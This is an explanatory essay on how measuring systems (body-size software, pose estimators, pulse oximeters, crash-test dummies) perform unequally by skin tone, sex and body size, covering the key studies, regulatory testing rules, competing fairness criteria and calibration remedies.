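The fashion retailer Zalando wants to recommend clothing sizes from photographs. A customer in tight-fitting clothes takes one picture from the front and one from the side. One program extracts the body's silhouette from each picture, and a second uses the silhouettes to build a three-dimensional model of the body and measure it.

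Loosley, Seifoddini and colleagues, in *Body Measurement Prediction Fairness*, described in 2023 how the company planned to audit this system. The audit produces four scores:

- For gender, the difference between the average errors for men and women.
- For body shape, the difference between small and large bodies. The researchers measure size by the area of the silhouette, adjusted for its height in the image, and fit a straight line to the errors. The score is the change along this line from the 5th to the 95th percentile of size.
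- For skin tone, the same calculation from the lightest to the deepest tones.
- For intersectional subgroups, the number of customers in clusters of similar shape and skin tone for whom the program does poorly.

The study first tests whether a difference is statistically significant, then whether it is large enough to matter. For silhouettes, the limit is an average error of 2 mm in the position of the outline. If the outline of a round waist is 2 mm too far out all the way round, the measured circumference is about 13 mm (2π × 2 mm) too large. That is less than the usual step between clothing sizes, so the limit is fairly strict.

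Skin tone was the hardest trait to record. The team couldn't ask customers for it and didn't trust software to estimate it, so four people with different racial backgrounds labelled the photographs on a five-point scale. Their labels fell within one step of each other for 62% of the images. In trial rounds, the labellers noticed that they tended to judge skin tone by facial features they associated with an ethnic group.

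The published results cover a demonstration model that Zalando never used with customers. Gender made no significant difference to its accuracy. Body shape had a significant effect in both views, and skin tone had one in the side view, but both effects were well below 2 mm. Loosley and colleagues also searched for clusters and found one, of people with deeper skin tones photographed from the side, but it disappeared when they applied stricter criteria. Few customers in the data had deep skin tones.

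The scheme is right to test whether accuracy varies with body shape, but it could miss some differences. If the program does badly on very thin and very large people and well on everyone between, a straight line fitted to the results may be flat and the score close to zero. The adjustment for height in the image, which stops people from seeming larger when they stand closer, also removes most of the information about how tall they are. The results cover only the silhouettes, and the next stage may be more sensitive to body shape, because programs that reconstruct a body from a picture often pull uncertain estimates towards an average body.

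### Height, weight and disability

Audits on photographs concentrate on gender, age and skin tone partly because annotators can guess these from a picture. They can't guess height, since a tall person far from the camera can cover as many pixels as a short person nearby. Weight is easier to judge, but loose clothing hides it, and many disabilities are invisible in a still image. Researchers who want these labels have to ask people or measure them.

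Participants in FHIBE gave their height and weight and could report disabilities and pregnancy, but the dataset contains these only as overall totals, to protect privacy. Outside researchers therefore can't link a person's height to the errors in locating that person's joints, and the published pose results don't include height, weight or disability either.

Casual Conversations v2, another dataset for fairness testing, records whether its 5,567 participants have a disability. But its videos mostly show only the head and shoulders, and nobody has marked the joints. A developer who wants to test a pose estimator on disabled people has to use smaller collections, such as the images of wheelchair users that Huang and colleagues gathered for WheelPose.

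The lack of measured bodies is most serious for programs that estimate the body's whole surface, because their output includes body shape, which an auditor can check only by knowing the person's real dimensions. Keypoints on a photograph can't supply those dimensions, because a program can match every keypoint with a body that is 10% too small and 10% too close to the camera.

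## Evidence from clinics and roads

Hospital records and crash databases cover people whom laboratories rarely test, such as the critically ill and the victims of real collisions. They can also show what happened afterwards, such as whether a patient was treated late. But nobody controlled the conditions, so groups that differ in skin tone or sex may also differ in illness, equipment or the cars they drive. Researchers have to separate these causes afterwards, using only what was recorded.

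### Missed low oxygen in hospital records

In December 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the letter that brought the oximeter problem to wide attention. They searched hospital records for oximeter readings with an arterial blood sample taken within ten minutes. The records covered patients receiving extra oxygen at the university's hospital in early 2020 and intensive care patients at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015. They counted how often an oximeter reading of 92% to 96%, which would reassure most doctors, was paired with a blood sample showing a saturation below 88%. Doctors call this occult hypoxaemia, or hidden low oxygen.

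| Hospitals | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 88 of 749 readings (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 readings (3.6%) |
| 178 other hospitals | 160 of 939 readings (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 readings (6.2%) |

Hidden low oxygen was about three times as common in Black patients in both sets. Adjusting the Michigan figures for age, sex and the state of the patient's circulation barely changed them.

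Later studies mostly agree on the direction but find a smaller gap. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* (Parr, Beech and colleagues, 2024) pooled 15 studies with 207,464 hospital patients. Black patients were 1.67 times as likely as white patients to have hidden low oxygen at least once, and Asian, Latino, Indigenous and other patients, grouped together, were 1.39 times as likely. Counting pairs of measurements instead of patients raised the ratio for Black patients to 2.31. All 15 studies had a moderate risk of bias, often because the records didn't list which oximeter the hospital had used. None covered outpatients, although many people use oximeters at home.

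The gap also appears outside adult intensive care. In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, which covered 1,061 patients, oximeters missed low oxygen in 9.6% of measurements in Black children and 5.8% in white children. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found a gap among American veterans on general wards. One good match between oximeter and blood sample made later readings somewhat trustworthy for white patients, but less so for Black patients. A doctor therefore can't rely on a patient's oximeter after checking it once against a blood sample.

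### From a wrong reading to late treatment

A wrong reading matters most when treatment depends on it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many American hospitals gave remdesivir and dexamethasone to patients whose oxygen saturation was below 94%. In *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry*, Fawzy, Wu and colleagues (2023) used records from 186 hospitals to find patients whose blood tests showed saturation below 94% but whose oximeter read 94% or more. After adjustment, the odds that the oximeter reading hid a need for treatment in this way were 46% higher for Black patients and 18% higher for Hispanic patients than for white patients.

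Patients with a hidden need waited somewhat longer for the drugs:

| Median hours to treatment | Oximeter hid the need | Oximeter showed the need |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| Hispanic patients | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| White patients | 7.1 | 7.2 |
| Everyone | 7.3 | 6.5 |

Differences in delay between the groups were not statistically significant, although the delay seems to affect only Black and Hispanic patients. Fawzy and colleagues conclude that falsely high readings delay treatment for patients of any race, and that Black patients get such readings more often.

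The patients with a hidden need also had 2.4 times the odds of returning to hospital within 30 days, though a median delay of 48 minutes seems too short to explain this. Their odds of dying were, if anything, slightly lower, possibly because their true saturation was closer to 94% than that of patients whose oximeter also read low. The two groups may therefore not have been equally ill.

The study probably misses the worst delays, because it included only patients who had a blood sample, which would have exposed the oximeter's error. It leaves out patients whose readings looked good enough that nobody drew blood.

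Wong, Charpignon and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, studied 87,971 patients and found more organ dysfunction and more deaths among those with hidden low oxygen. This doesn't show that the wrong readings caused any of the deaths, because failing circulation can both disturb an oximeter and kill the patient. Parr and colleagues say only that Black patients with hidden low oxygen "may" get worse treatment than white patients with the same problem, and they use "may" only for low-certainty evidence.

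*Differential pulse oximetry readings between ethnic groups and delayed transfer* compared 748 COVID-19 patients at a British hospital when staff moved them to intensive care. Oximeter readings were similar across ethnic groups, but median arterial saturation, measured in blood rather than through the skin, was 94.4% in white patients, 93.0% in Black and mixed-ethnicity patients and 91.6% in Indian and Pakistani patients. White patients took 26 breaths a minute on average and the other two groups took 30 or 31, which also suggests that those two groups were sicker at transfer. Doctors' reliance on the oximeter would explain this pattern, but so would patients in those groups coming to hospital later in their illness.

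### What hospital records mix together

Recorded race is a poor substitute for skin tone, and some results are hard to explain by pigment alone. Barker and Wilson cite a study of COVID-19 patients whose true oxygen saturation was 85% to 89%. The oximeters read 5.8 points too high on average in Asian patients, 3.9 in Black patients and 2.4 in white patients. If melanin were the only cause, the error should have been largest in Black patients, who usually have the darkest skin.

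If low oxygen is more common in one group of patients than in another, their error rates can differ even when the oximeter works equally well for both. Suppose that in each group it gives a reassuring reading of 92% to 96% for one-fifth of the patients with low oxygen and three-fifths of the others. If 5% of the first group have low oxygen, 1.7% of its reassuring readings will be wrong. If 10% of the second group do, the figure will be 3.6%, only because more of its patients have low oxygen. Sjoding and colleagues counted errors among reassuring readings, which is what a doctor at the bedside needs to know, but that rate depends on how common low oxygen is in each group. Counting errors among patients whose blood oxygen is known to be low avoids much of this problem.

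The delay between the oximeter reading and the blood draw is another difficulty, because a patient's saturation can change within ten minutes. Doctors often draw blood because someone is getting worse. The blood then contains less oxygen than the oximeter measured a few minutes earlier, so the oximeter appears to read too high. This would distort the comparison between groups only if the delay or the speed of decline differed between them. In the study of hospitalised children, the median delay was four minutes in both groups, so a longer wait for Black children can't explain their higher rate.

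The scatter in hospital data also suggests that something besides pigment affects the readings. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* lists results from 151,070 pairs of measurements that Burnett and colleagues took from patients under anaesthesia. The mean error was +0.6 points in Black patients and −0.2 in white patients, with standard deviations of 9.1 and 6.3. In the 2005 volunteer tests, by contrast, dark skin shifted the readings without scattering them more widely.

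The wider scatter of errors among Black patients may do more harm than the shift in their mean error. If the errors were normally distributed and the true saturation were 86%, an oximeter would read 92% or more for about 16% of white patients and 28% of Black patients. If Black patients had the same mean error but the white patients' scatter, their figure would be 20%. The shift therefore accounts for about a third of the difference in this example. Unstable patients, poor circulation or unequal delays could account for the rest.

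Hospitals also buy different oximeters. Barker and Wilson, both executives at the oximeter maker Masimo, object that nearly all the recent hospital studies pool devices from several manufacturers. They have a commercial interest in saying so, but they are right that such a study can't show which devices are at fault. If hospitals with many Black patients tend to buy cheaper, less accurate sensors, the pooled data will show a racial disparity even if each sensor is equally accurate on all skin colors.

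### Measuring skin colour at the bedside

To answer these objections, researchers must plan the measurements in advance. The largest study to do so is *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, published in January 2026. At 24 English intensive-care units, staff clipped two of the five study oximeters to a patient's fingers, waited for the readings to settle, recorded them and immediately drew blood. They measured skin colour on the back of the hand with a spectrophotometer. The researchers deliberately recruited more patients with dark skin than a random sample would contain.

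All five oximeters read higher on dark skin. The difference between a typical dark-skinned patient (an individual typology angle of −44°) and a typical light-skinned one (46°) was only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on the device, but it had a large effect on missed cases. The National Health Service had told COVID-19 patients at home to seek medical help if their oximeter showed 94% or less. Among patients whose true saturation was 92% or lower, the oximeters read above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases on light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% on dark skin. The rate on dark skin was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high, depending on the device.

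A short calculation shows how a small shift in mean error can have such an effect. If patients have a true saturation of 91% and an oximeter's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the reading will exceed 94% in 7% of cases when the mean error is zero and in 23% when it is 1.5 points. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) rises only from 2.0 to 2.5 points, so the device would meet a 3-point limit with either mean error. In the English data, too, the RMSE showed no consistent pattern across skin tones.

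All five devices tended to read too low when oxygen was high, so the upward shift on dark skin brought some readings closer to the truth, and false alarms were rarer. The shift is dangerous mainly when oxygen is low. The devices were cheap fingertip models for home use, but the study tested them on ventilated patients, whose poor circulation may have made the effect of skin tone larger than it would be at home.

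One earlier prospective study of 394 intensive-care patients found larger errors on darker skin, while another of 400 inpatients and outpatients found no effect. In both studies, researchers judged skin tone subjectively.

In March 2026, a Brazilian study by Barros, Pinheiro and colleagues, *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit*, tested three oximeters on 100 patients at one hospital. It also measured skin colour, and found no significant effect of skin tone. But its regression results imply that two of the three devices read about 2 points higher at an ITA of −50° than at 50°, a larger difference than the English study found. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 5 points higher on dark skin to 1 point lower. With only ten dark-skinned patients, the study could not have ruled out an effect of the size seen in England.

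Barros and colleagues found a clear effect of age, with oximeters reading 0.05 to 0.06 points higher per year of age. A 40-year age difference therefore corresponds to about 2 points. Few hospital studies of skin tone were designed to examine age, yet age could matter as much as skin tone. Age differences can also distort comparisons by race. In Fawzy and colleagues' data, for example, Black patients were on average younger than white patients, which would make the racial gap look smaller in a study that did not adjust for age.

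The Brazilian patients also show that self-reported race can be a poor proxy for skin colour. Of the 100 patients, 79 called themselves white, but only 17 of the 100 had skin that measured as light or intermediate on the spectrophotometer.

### Breathing events during sleep

In obstructive sleep apnoea, the throat repeatedly narrows or closes during sleep, and a sleep laboratory counts how often this happens per hour. When airflow falls without stopping, the event often counts only if the person's oxygen saturation also drops by a set amount. *Sex, but Not Race, Influences OSA Diagnosis* (Subramanian, Miner and colleagues, 2025) reports that Medicare and many American insurers require a drop of 4 percentage points. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine also accepts a drop of 3 points or a brief awakening.

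In November 2026 Ali Azarbarzin and colleagues at Mass General Brigham reported that the 4-point rule leaves out more breathing events in Black people than in white people. They identified events from airflow alone in two large American cohorts. The share of these events that also met the rule's oxygen criterion was 21% lower in Black than in white participants in one cohort and 20% lower in the other (*Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients*, 2026). For example, if 50% of events counted in white participants, about 40% would count in Black participants.

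A constant error can't cause this, because it cancels when the software subtracts one reading from another. The error has to grow as oxygen falls, as it did in the volunteer studies. Suppose a sleeper's saturation falls from 95% to 90.5%, a drop of 4.5 points. If the oximeter reads 0.5 points too high at 95% and 1.3 points too high at 90.5%, it shows a drop of 3.7 points, which is too small to count as an event.

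Azarbarzin and colleagues also scored the events by the change in heart rate, which doesn't depend on oxygen. This method showed no comparable racial difference, so the Black participants probably did not have milder events. In both cohorts, Black participants with worse scores on the heart-rate measure were more likely to die or have cardiovascular disease. Their scores on the oxygen-based measures were not significantly linked to these outcomes.

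An oximeter error could explain the results, but so could a difference in the sleepers' bodies. Haemoglobin loses little oxygen when it is nearly full, so a person who starts with a higher saturation can have a smaller drop during the same pause in breathing. In *Disparities in objective sleep measures among individuals who have undergone polysomnographic studies*, oximeter readings averaged 1.6 points higher in Black than in white patients after adjustment. Only blood samples could show whether the Black patients had more oxygen or the oximeters read too high.

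Subramanian and colleagues compared the 3-point and 4-point rules in 1,354 records from an urban hospital and found a difference by sex but none by race. They had expected the 4-point rule to exclude more patients from racial minorities. Both studies can be right because they measured different things. Doctors usually diagnose sleep apnoea from five events an hour. If a person's measured count is 20% too low, they lose the diagnosis only if their true count is between 5 and 6.25. Many more patients could keep the diagnosis but move to a lower grade of severity, which can affect their treatment.

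### Women and men in comparable crashes

Far more men than women die on American roads, largely because men drive more and take more risks. Finding out whether cars protect women as well as men therefore requires comparing the two in similar crashes.

Using a national sample of crashes from 1998 to 2008, Dipan Bose, Maria Segui-Gomez and Jeff Crandall estimated in 2011 that belted female drivers had 47% higher odds of severe injury than belted male drivers in comparable crashes (95% confidence interval 28% to 70%). In 2019, Jason Forman and colleagues at the University of Virginia studied about 31,000 belted occupants in frontal crashes up to 2015. They found that women had 73% higher odds of serious injury than men, after adjusting for age, height, body mass index, vehicle model year and crash severity.

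Crash severity here means delta-v, the change in a vehicle's speed during the impact. If two vehicles collide head-on and lock together, the change for the first is

Δv₁ = closing speed × m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two vehicles. When a 1,400 kg car meets a 2,200 kg pickup at a closing speed of 80 km/h, the car's speed changes by 49 km/h and the pickup's by 31. Adjusting for delta-v therefore allows for much of the disadvantage of driving a light car. It doesn't allow for the pickup's higher and stiffer front, which can push further into the car. Investigators also often have to estimate delta-v from the damage, and errors in those estimates leave part of the difference in severity uncorrected.

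Adjusting for height also has a limit. If men average 176 cm with a standard deviation of 7 cm, only about 3% of them are as short as an average woman of 163 cm. The statistical model therefore has to estimate the effect of height from a few short men and tall women. The motion-capture study had a similar problem, because all the shorter people in it were women.

### Vehicle size, crash type and newer cars

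Matthew Brumbelow and Jessica Jermakian of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, argued in 2021 that much of the injury gap between women and men comes from differences in their vehicles and crashes. In the frontal crashes they studied, women were three times as likely as men to suffer a moderate injury, such as a broken bone, and twice as likely to suffer a serious one, such as a collapsed lung. But more than 20% of the men were in pickups, compared with less than 5% of the women. Men were also more likely to be driving the striking vehicle, which is usually safer than being in the one struck.

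Brumbelow and Jermakian then kept only crashes in which the vehicles were reasonably well matched. Women were still twice as likely as men to suffer a moderate injury but only slightly more likely to suffer a serious one. The remaining gap was especially clear for leg injuries.

Vehicle type alone can't account for all of this. Suppose the chance of injury is 3% in a car, 2% in an SUV or minivan and 1.5% in a pickup, for both sexes. If 70% of the women and 60% of the men who crash are in cars, and 5% of the women and 20% of the men are in pickups, women's overall risk is only about 7% higher. Most of the reduction that Brumbelow and Jermakian found must therefore have come from other differences between the crashes, such as who hit whom, or from larger differences in risk between vehicles than this example assumes.

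Federal researchers use a method that removes most of these differences at once. Double-pair comparison, which the physicist Leonard Evans developed in the 1980s, compares people who were sitting in the same car. For drivers, the ratio is

R = (female driver deaths / male passenger deaths) ÷ (male driver deaths / male passenger deaths)

The first fraction comes from cars with a female driver and a male front passenger, and the second from cars with two men in front. If 118 female drivers died for every 100 of their male passengers, and 100 male drivers died for every 100 of their male passengers, R is 1.18 and a woman's risk of death is 18% higher than a man's. The driver and passenger were in the same crash, so vehicle size and crash type largely cancel out. The method does not directly measure the risk to people who drive alone, and it covers deaths but not the injuries counted in the other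 studies.

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, estimated in 2013 that a woman was about 17% more likely to die than a man of the same age in a similar impact. In 2022 its researchers, Eun Young Noh and colleagues, broke the difference down by the age of the vehicle:

| Model years | Extra risk of death for women in the front seats |
|---|---|
| 1960 to 2009 | 18.3% |
| 2010 to 2020 | 6.3% |
| 2015 to 2020 | 2.9% |

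The disparity in deaths has clearly shrunk, though the last figure is much less certain because it is based on far fewer deaths. The injury studies can't confirm that the disparity in broken legs has also shrunk, because most of the crashes they covered involved older cars.

### What crash records can prove about the dummy

None of these studies compared cars designed with different dummies. Women could have a higher injury rate because engineers fitted belts and air bags to a mid-sized man, or because women's bones and necks break more easily under the same load, whatever dummy the engineers used.

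Women's odds of injury remain higher than men's after adjustment for height and weight, which is the finding most relevant to the dummy. The small female dummy is essentially a scaled-down man, so it can represent only the effects of size. If Forman and colleagues' estimate is right, size does not fully explain the difference, and scaling leaves something out. However, the data include few short men, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

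Evans found in 2001 that women between 20 and 35 were about 28% more likely to die than men of the same age in similar crashes, but that the gap shrank later in life. Women are shorter than men on average at every age, so height alone can't explain why the gap shrank.

The narrower gap between women and men in newer cars doesn't show whether better dummies helped. American rules began to use the small female dummy in 2000, but carmakers were also improving air bags, strengthening the passenger compartment, and adding belts that tighten in a crash and then yield slightly to protect the chest. Brumbelow and Jermakian concluded that existing crash-test programmes had helped women as much as men. The institute's older frontal test used a mid-sized male dummy, so designing for a man evidently protects women too. A better female dummy might still help, particularly in protecting the legs.

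In side crashes, Brumbelow and Jermakian found about equal odds of moderate injury for women and men. The institute has used small female dummies in its side test since 2003, but they may not explain this result, because side and frontal crashes load the body differently and many of the cars in the data were older than the test.

### Pose estimation in use

There is very little comparable evidence on pose estimators in everyday use. Companies sell cameras that detect falls in care homes and systems that monitor drivers for inattention, but few published studies break down their errors in use by body size, skin tone or disability. The public mostly hears of individual complaints, such as a Chinese car blogger's 2022 report that his Xpeng kept registering him as asleep because his eyes were small. His case concerned the eyes rather than the body's joints, and one complaint can't show how often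 such errors happen.

Hospitals already test patients' blood as part of their care, so researchers can use the results to check oximeter readings. Fall detectors have no comparable routine check. Their logs record true and false alarms but not the falls the software missed. Staff may find a resident on the floor and write a report, but a resident who gets up unaided may tell nobody. A detector can therefore appear from its log to work well for the people whose falls it misses.

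A single home also has too few falls to study. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 90% in one group from 80% in another, researchers need about 200 falls in each. If residents fall 1.5 times a year on average, that means observing about 133 residents per group for a year. If only one resident in 20 belongs to the smaller group, the study needs nearly 2,700 residents, and someone has to record the relevant traits of each. Many operators also delete the video quickly to protect privacy, which removes the only means of checking the software's results.

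Road-safety researchers can't easily fill the gap for driver monitoring. A police report gives the driver's age and sex but rarely records whether the camera had lost track of the driver's head before the crash. Carmakers may hold this data, along with the software version, but outsiders usually can't link it to crash records.

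## Testing rules, fairness standards and remedies

Few rules require makers of fall detectors or driver monitors to show that their products work for people of different sizes and skin tones. Oximeter makers face more scrutiny, and regulators have proposed much stricter tests since the 2020 hospital findings.

### From ten volunteers to 150

FDA guidance from 2013 recommends that companies test a medical oximeter on at least ten healthy people before selling it in the United States. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft from January, would replace that guidance.

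| | 2013 guidance | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | At least 10 | At least 150 |
| Paired oximeter and blood readings | At least 200 | At least 3,000 |
| Range of skin tones | Two "darkly pigmented" people, or 15% of the sample if that is more | At least 25% of people in each of three bands of the Monk scale (1–4, 5–7 and 8–10) |
| How staff establish skin tone | Not specified | Monk chart and colorimeter at the forehead, colorimeter at the sensor site |
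| Typical or recommended limit on overall RMSE | 3.0 points for finger clips and wraps, 3.5 for ear clips and sensors that read reflected light | Under 3 for every type, with 95% confidence |
| Limit on the difference in mean error between skin tones | None | Under 3.5 points at saturations of 70–85%, under 1.5 above 85% |

A study of 150 people would include at least 38 in the darkest Monk band, and at least half of those would need an individual typology angle (ITA) of −50° or below, measured at the forehead. A study could no longer fill the quota only with volunteers who look dark to an observer.

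Companies would have to meet the limit on the gap both when comparing mean errors between the three Monk bands and when estimating how much the mean error changes over 100° of ITA at the sensor site. Both results would need 95% confidence, so a small study with a promising average would fail. The FDA also wants the analysis to cover everyone enrolled, with a count of incomplete readings, which makes it harder for a company to improve its figures by dropping people with weak signals.

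Some existing devices would probably fail. In the UCSF tests, the Masimo MightySat's mean error at saturations of 70–80% was 3.7 points higher in the darkest third of volunteers than in the lightest. The Nellcor tabletop monitor's gap was 2.6 points, which could pass if the study were large enough. (UCSF grouped people by fingertip colour instead of Monk band, so the comparison is rough.)

A device could also pass and still miss far more cases of low oxygen on dark skin than on light skin. In the English intensive-care study, the smallest gap among the five oximeters was 0.6 points over 90° of ITA, well inside the 1.5-point limit. Yet all five missed low oxygen at least 2.3 times as often in dark-skinned patients.

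The draft sets quotas for skin tone and sex, with at least 40% men and 40% women in each Monk band. It sets none for age or body mass index, which companies would only have to report. The volunteers would be healthy adults, and companies could use an electronic tester to check performance with a weak pulse, so the study would not need to include anyone with both dark skin and a weak pulse from cold hands.

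For oximeters already on sale, the FDA recommends that manufacturers collect and submit new data. It plans to publish a list of devices that have shown comparable performance across skin tones, but it does not propose to withdraw the others.

None of this is in force, and even final FDA guidance is a recommendation that companies need not follow if they comply with the underlying law. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the document under a new title, but the agency did not finish it that year. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it is on the second-tier list for fiscal 2027, which holds documents the agency will publish if resources permit. The FDA appears not to have published a final version by early December 2026.

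ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), the third edition of the international oximeter standard, came out in April and requires more participants with a wider range of skin tones, a lower maximum RMSE, and a calculation of how much the mean error differs with pigmentation. ISO standards are voluntary, but regulators often accept them as evidence, so a company that sells worldwide has a reason to follow this one before the FDA decides.

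### A dummy for the average woman

In November 2025 the US Department of Transportation unveiled the design of a more advanced small female dummy, THOR-05F. It has more than 150 sensors, and its neck, pelvis and legs are modelled on women's bodies. The department still had to adopt a final rule before the dummy could be used in official tests. Some carmakers objected that the dummy may exaggerate the risk of injury.

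THOR-05F addresses the complaint that the older dummy is essentially a scaled-down man. But like the older dummy, it represents a very small woman, about 150 cm tall and 49 kg, so the size gap between the small female and mid-sized male dummies remains.

European researchers have concentrated on that gap. In 2022 a Swedish team under Astrid Linder presented a prototype dummy of an average woman, 162 cm tall and 62 kg, for studying whiplash in rear impacts. Svensson (2026), in *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, tested average female and male dummies in seats from a Saab 9-3 and an Audi A4. Injury records from real crashes had already shown that each seat protected women and men differently. At 16 km/h the two dummies moved in noticeably different ways, so a test with only the male dummy would not have predicted the female dummy's response.

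This is good evidence that one dummy can't stand in for the other, at least in these seats, but weaker evidence that a female dummy would lead to safer seats. To show that it would, researchers would need to test many seats and find that fewer women are injured in the ones that score better with the female dummy. Svensson notes that regulatory and consumer tests still use the average male to represent the average adult.

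### What binds the makers of pose estimators

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide a "high-risk" AI system to train and test it on data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom customers will use it. The Act does not specify a minimum number of participants or a maximum difference in accuracy between groups. It leaves such details to technical standards, which European standards bodies have been slow to finish.

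The duty was originally due to apply from August 2026 for systems in listed uses, such as employment, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In spring 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments both backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

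Whether the duty covers a pose estimator depends on what someone builds with it:

- A gait-analysis program is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside body's approval.
- A camera system that evaluates workers' performance from their movements is high-risk too.
- A fitness app that counts squats normally is not.
- Cars come under separate vehicle rules, so the data duty does not apply directly to driver monitoring.

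The duty falls mainly on the company that sells the finished system. A start-up that builds a gait program on a free pose estimator is responsible for the data, although it may have no way to find out who was in the training photographs. Component suppliers must normally give such a company the information it needs, but the Act exempts most free and open-source components, and many widely used pose estimators are free.

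Euro NCAP, a consumer programme that awards cars safety ratings, gives drivers some protection. To score points for driver monitoring, a carmaker must supply evidence that its system works for women and men from small to large, for all six Fitzpatrick skin types and for a range of eyelid openings. A requirement like this addresses the complaint of the Xpeng driver whose car wrongly classified him as asleep. The programme is voluntary, though, and the public doesn't see the carmaker's evidence.

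In the United States, no general federal rule requires developers to test a pose estimator on different groups, but the FDA can ask for evidence if a pose-based product is a medical device.

The British government commissioned an independent review of equity in medical devices, led by the public-health researcher Margaret Whitehead, which made 18 recommendations in March 2024. The panel found no NHS study showing that oximeter errors had led to worse care for patients with dark skin, but judged the potential for harm to be clear. It also urged developers of medical AI to be open about how diverse and complete their data are. The government accepted the review's conclusions, but the recommendations do not legally bind software companies.

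### Which of two oximeters is fairer?

Any permitted disparity reflects a view of what fairness requires. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two oximeters and accepts an RMSE of up to 3 points.

| | RMSE on light skin | RMSE on dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Device A | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Device B | 1.5 | 2.5 |

If fairness means equal error across groups, the hospital should buy A. If it means a minimum accuracy for every group, either device is acceptable, because all four errors are below 3. If it means the best result for the worst-served group, the hospital should buy B, because its largest error is 2.5, compared with 2.8 for A.

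Requiring equal error here means choosing A, even though it is less accurate than B for everyone. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection: equality can make some people worse off and nobody better off. But equality matters when people use a measurement to allocate something scarce. If a hospital ranks patients for its last intensive-care beds by their oxygen readings, and the device reads 1.5 points too high only on dark skin, dark-skinned patients will lose places they should have had. To prevent this, the hospital needs equal mean errors, which equal RMSEs don't guarantee.

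A minimum standard avoids levelling down, but the result depends on where the limit is set. At 2.6 points only B would pass, and at 2.0 neither would. The committees behind the ISO standard describe its requirements as "achievable within the limits of existing technology". That is a practical way to set a limit, but a patient may need better accuracy than current technology provides. If both pass, a minimum standard also gives the hospital no reason to prefer B, although B is better for both groups.

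Choosing by the worst-served group resembles John Rawls's principle that inequalities should benefit the worst off. It can make accuracy much worse for one group to improve it slightly for another. If B's error on dark skin were 2.9, the hospital would have to buy A, which would lower the error on dark skin by 0.1 but raise the error on light skin from 1.5 to 2.8. The worst-served group is also often the smallest in a study, so its measured error may be high by chance.

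For most clinical purchases, a sensible rule is to reject any device that is too inaccurate for even one group, then choose the device with the lowest error in the group it measures least accurately. A buyer following this rule would choose device B.

The FDA's draft follows none of the three ideas exactly. It limits the RMSE for everyone together and the difference in mean error between groups, but not the RMSE within each group. Suppose a device has a mean error of zero on lighter skin, and on the darkest band reads 2.9 points too high at low saturations and 0.9 too high at higher ones. Let the scatter have a standard deviation of 1.5 points throughout, with a third of the readings from the darkest band and half of each band's readings at low saturations. The darkest band's RMSE at low saturations is then

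√(2.9² + 1.5²) = 3.3

The overall RMSE is 1.9. With about 50 people in each band, the device could meet both the overall limit and the limits on the gap between Monk bands, even though its error where accuracy matters most is above 3 in the darkest band.

### Broader training data

Collecting data from more kinds of people is the obvious remedy when software fails because it was trained on too few bodies like the user's. Users don't have to state their weight or ancestry for this to work. More varied data improved both the STAR body model and pose estimates for wheelchair users.

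More data won't help when the error comes from consistently misplaced labels or, as in an LED oximeter, from the light source.

Xiang and colleagues also raise an ethical objection, which is that some marginalised groups already face heavy surveillance and gathering more pictures of them adds to this "hypervisibility". The researchers prefer to find the specific cause of an error first. For example, when face-verification software did worse on women, they traced the problem to more varied hairstyles, which a developer can address without recruiting more people from any one group.

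### Correcting for a measured trait

A device could measure the wearer's skin colour and adjust the reading. In the English study, the oximeter with the largest gap read 1.5 points higher at an ITA of −44° than at 46°, or about 0.017 points per degree. If the relationship were a straight line, a simple correction would be

corrected reading = reading − 0.017 × (46 − ITA)

The device would subtract 1.5 points for a patient with an ITA of −44° and 0.6 points for one with an ITA of 10°. This method treats skin tone as continuous and needs no racial category. Tufts University's ChromaSense oximeter is a design of this kind.

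The main objection to the correction is that it depends on measuring the trait accurately. Two commercial instruments differed by an average of 36° on the same foreheads, which would change the corrected oxygen reading by 0.6 points. A single slope would also correct too little at low saturations, where the error is larger.

Motion capture allows a more individual correction, which subtracts each person's own joint offsets, as in the webcam experiment with six adults. But a laboratory with a marker system has less need of video software, and a physiotherapist with only a phone can't measure the offsets.

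### Separate calibration and the case of lung function

Calibrating by group is simpler, because it requires only the person's group. If the groups are racial, the correction will be wrong for many of their members. In the study by Lipnick and colleagues, ITAs ranged from −76° to 39° among people who identified as Black or African American. By the slope above, someone with an ITA of −30° needs a correction of 1.3 points. If a device subtracted 1.3 points from every Black patient's reading, the reading would be 1.2 points too low for the lightest person in the group, who needed a correction of only 0.1, and 0.7 too high for the darkest, who needed 2.0.

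Doctors used race in this way for decades to interpret lung-function tests. A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out, and software compares the result with the amount expected for someone of the same age, height and sex. American laboratories commonly lowered the expected amount by 10% to 15% for Black patients. The historian Lundy Braun has traced the idea to the era of slavery, when the physician Samuel Cartwright used supposed differences in lung capacity to defend forced labour. In 2012 an international group, the Global Lung Function Initiative, replaced the flat percentages with separate equations for several ethnic groups, based on data from more than 70,000 healthy non-smokers.

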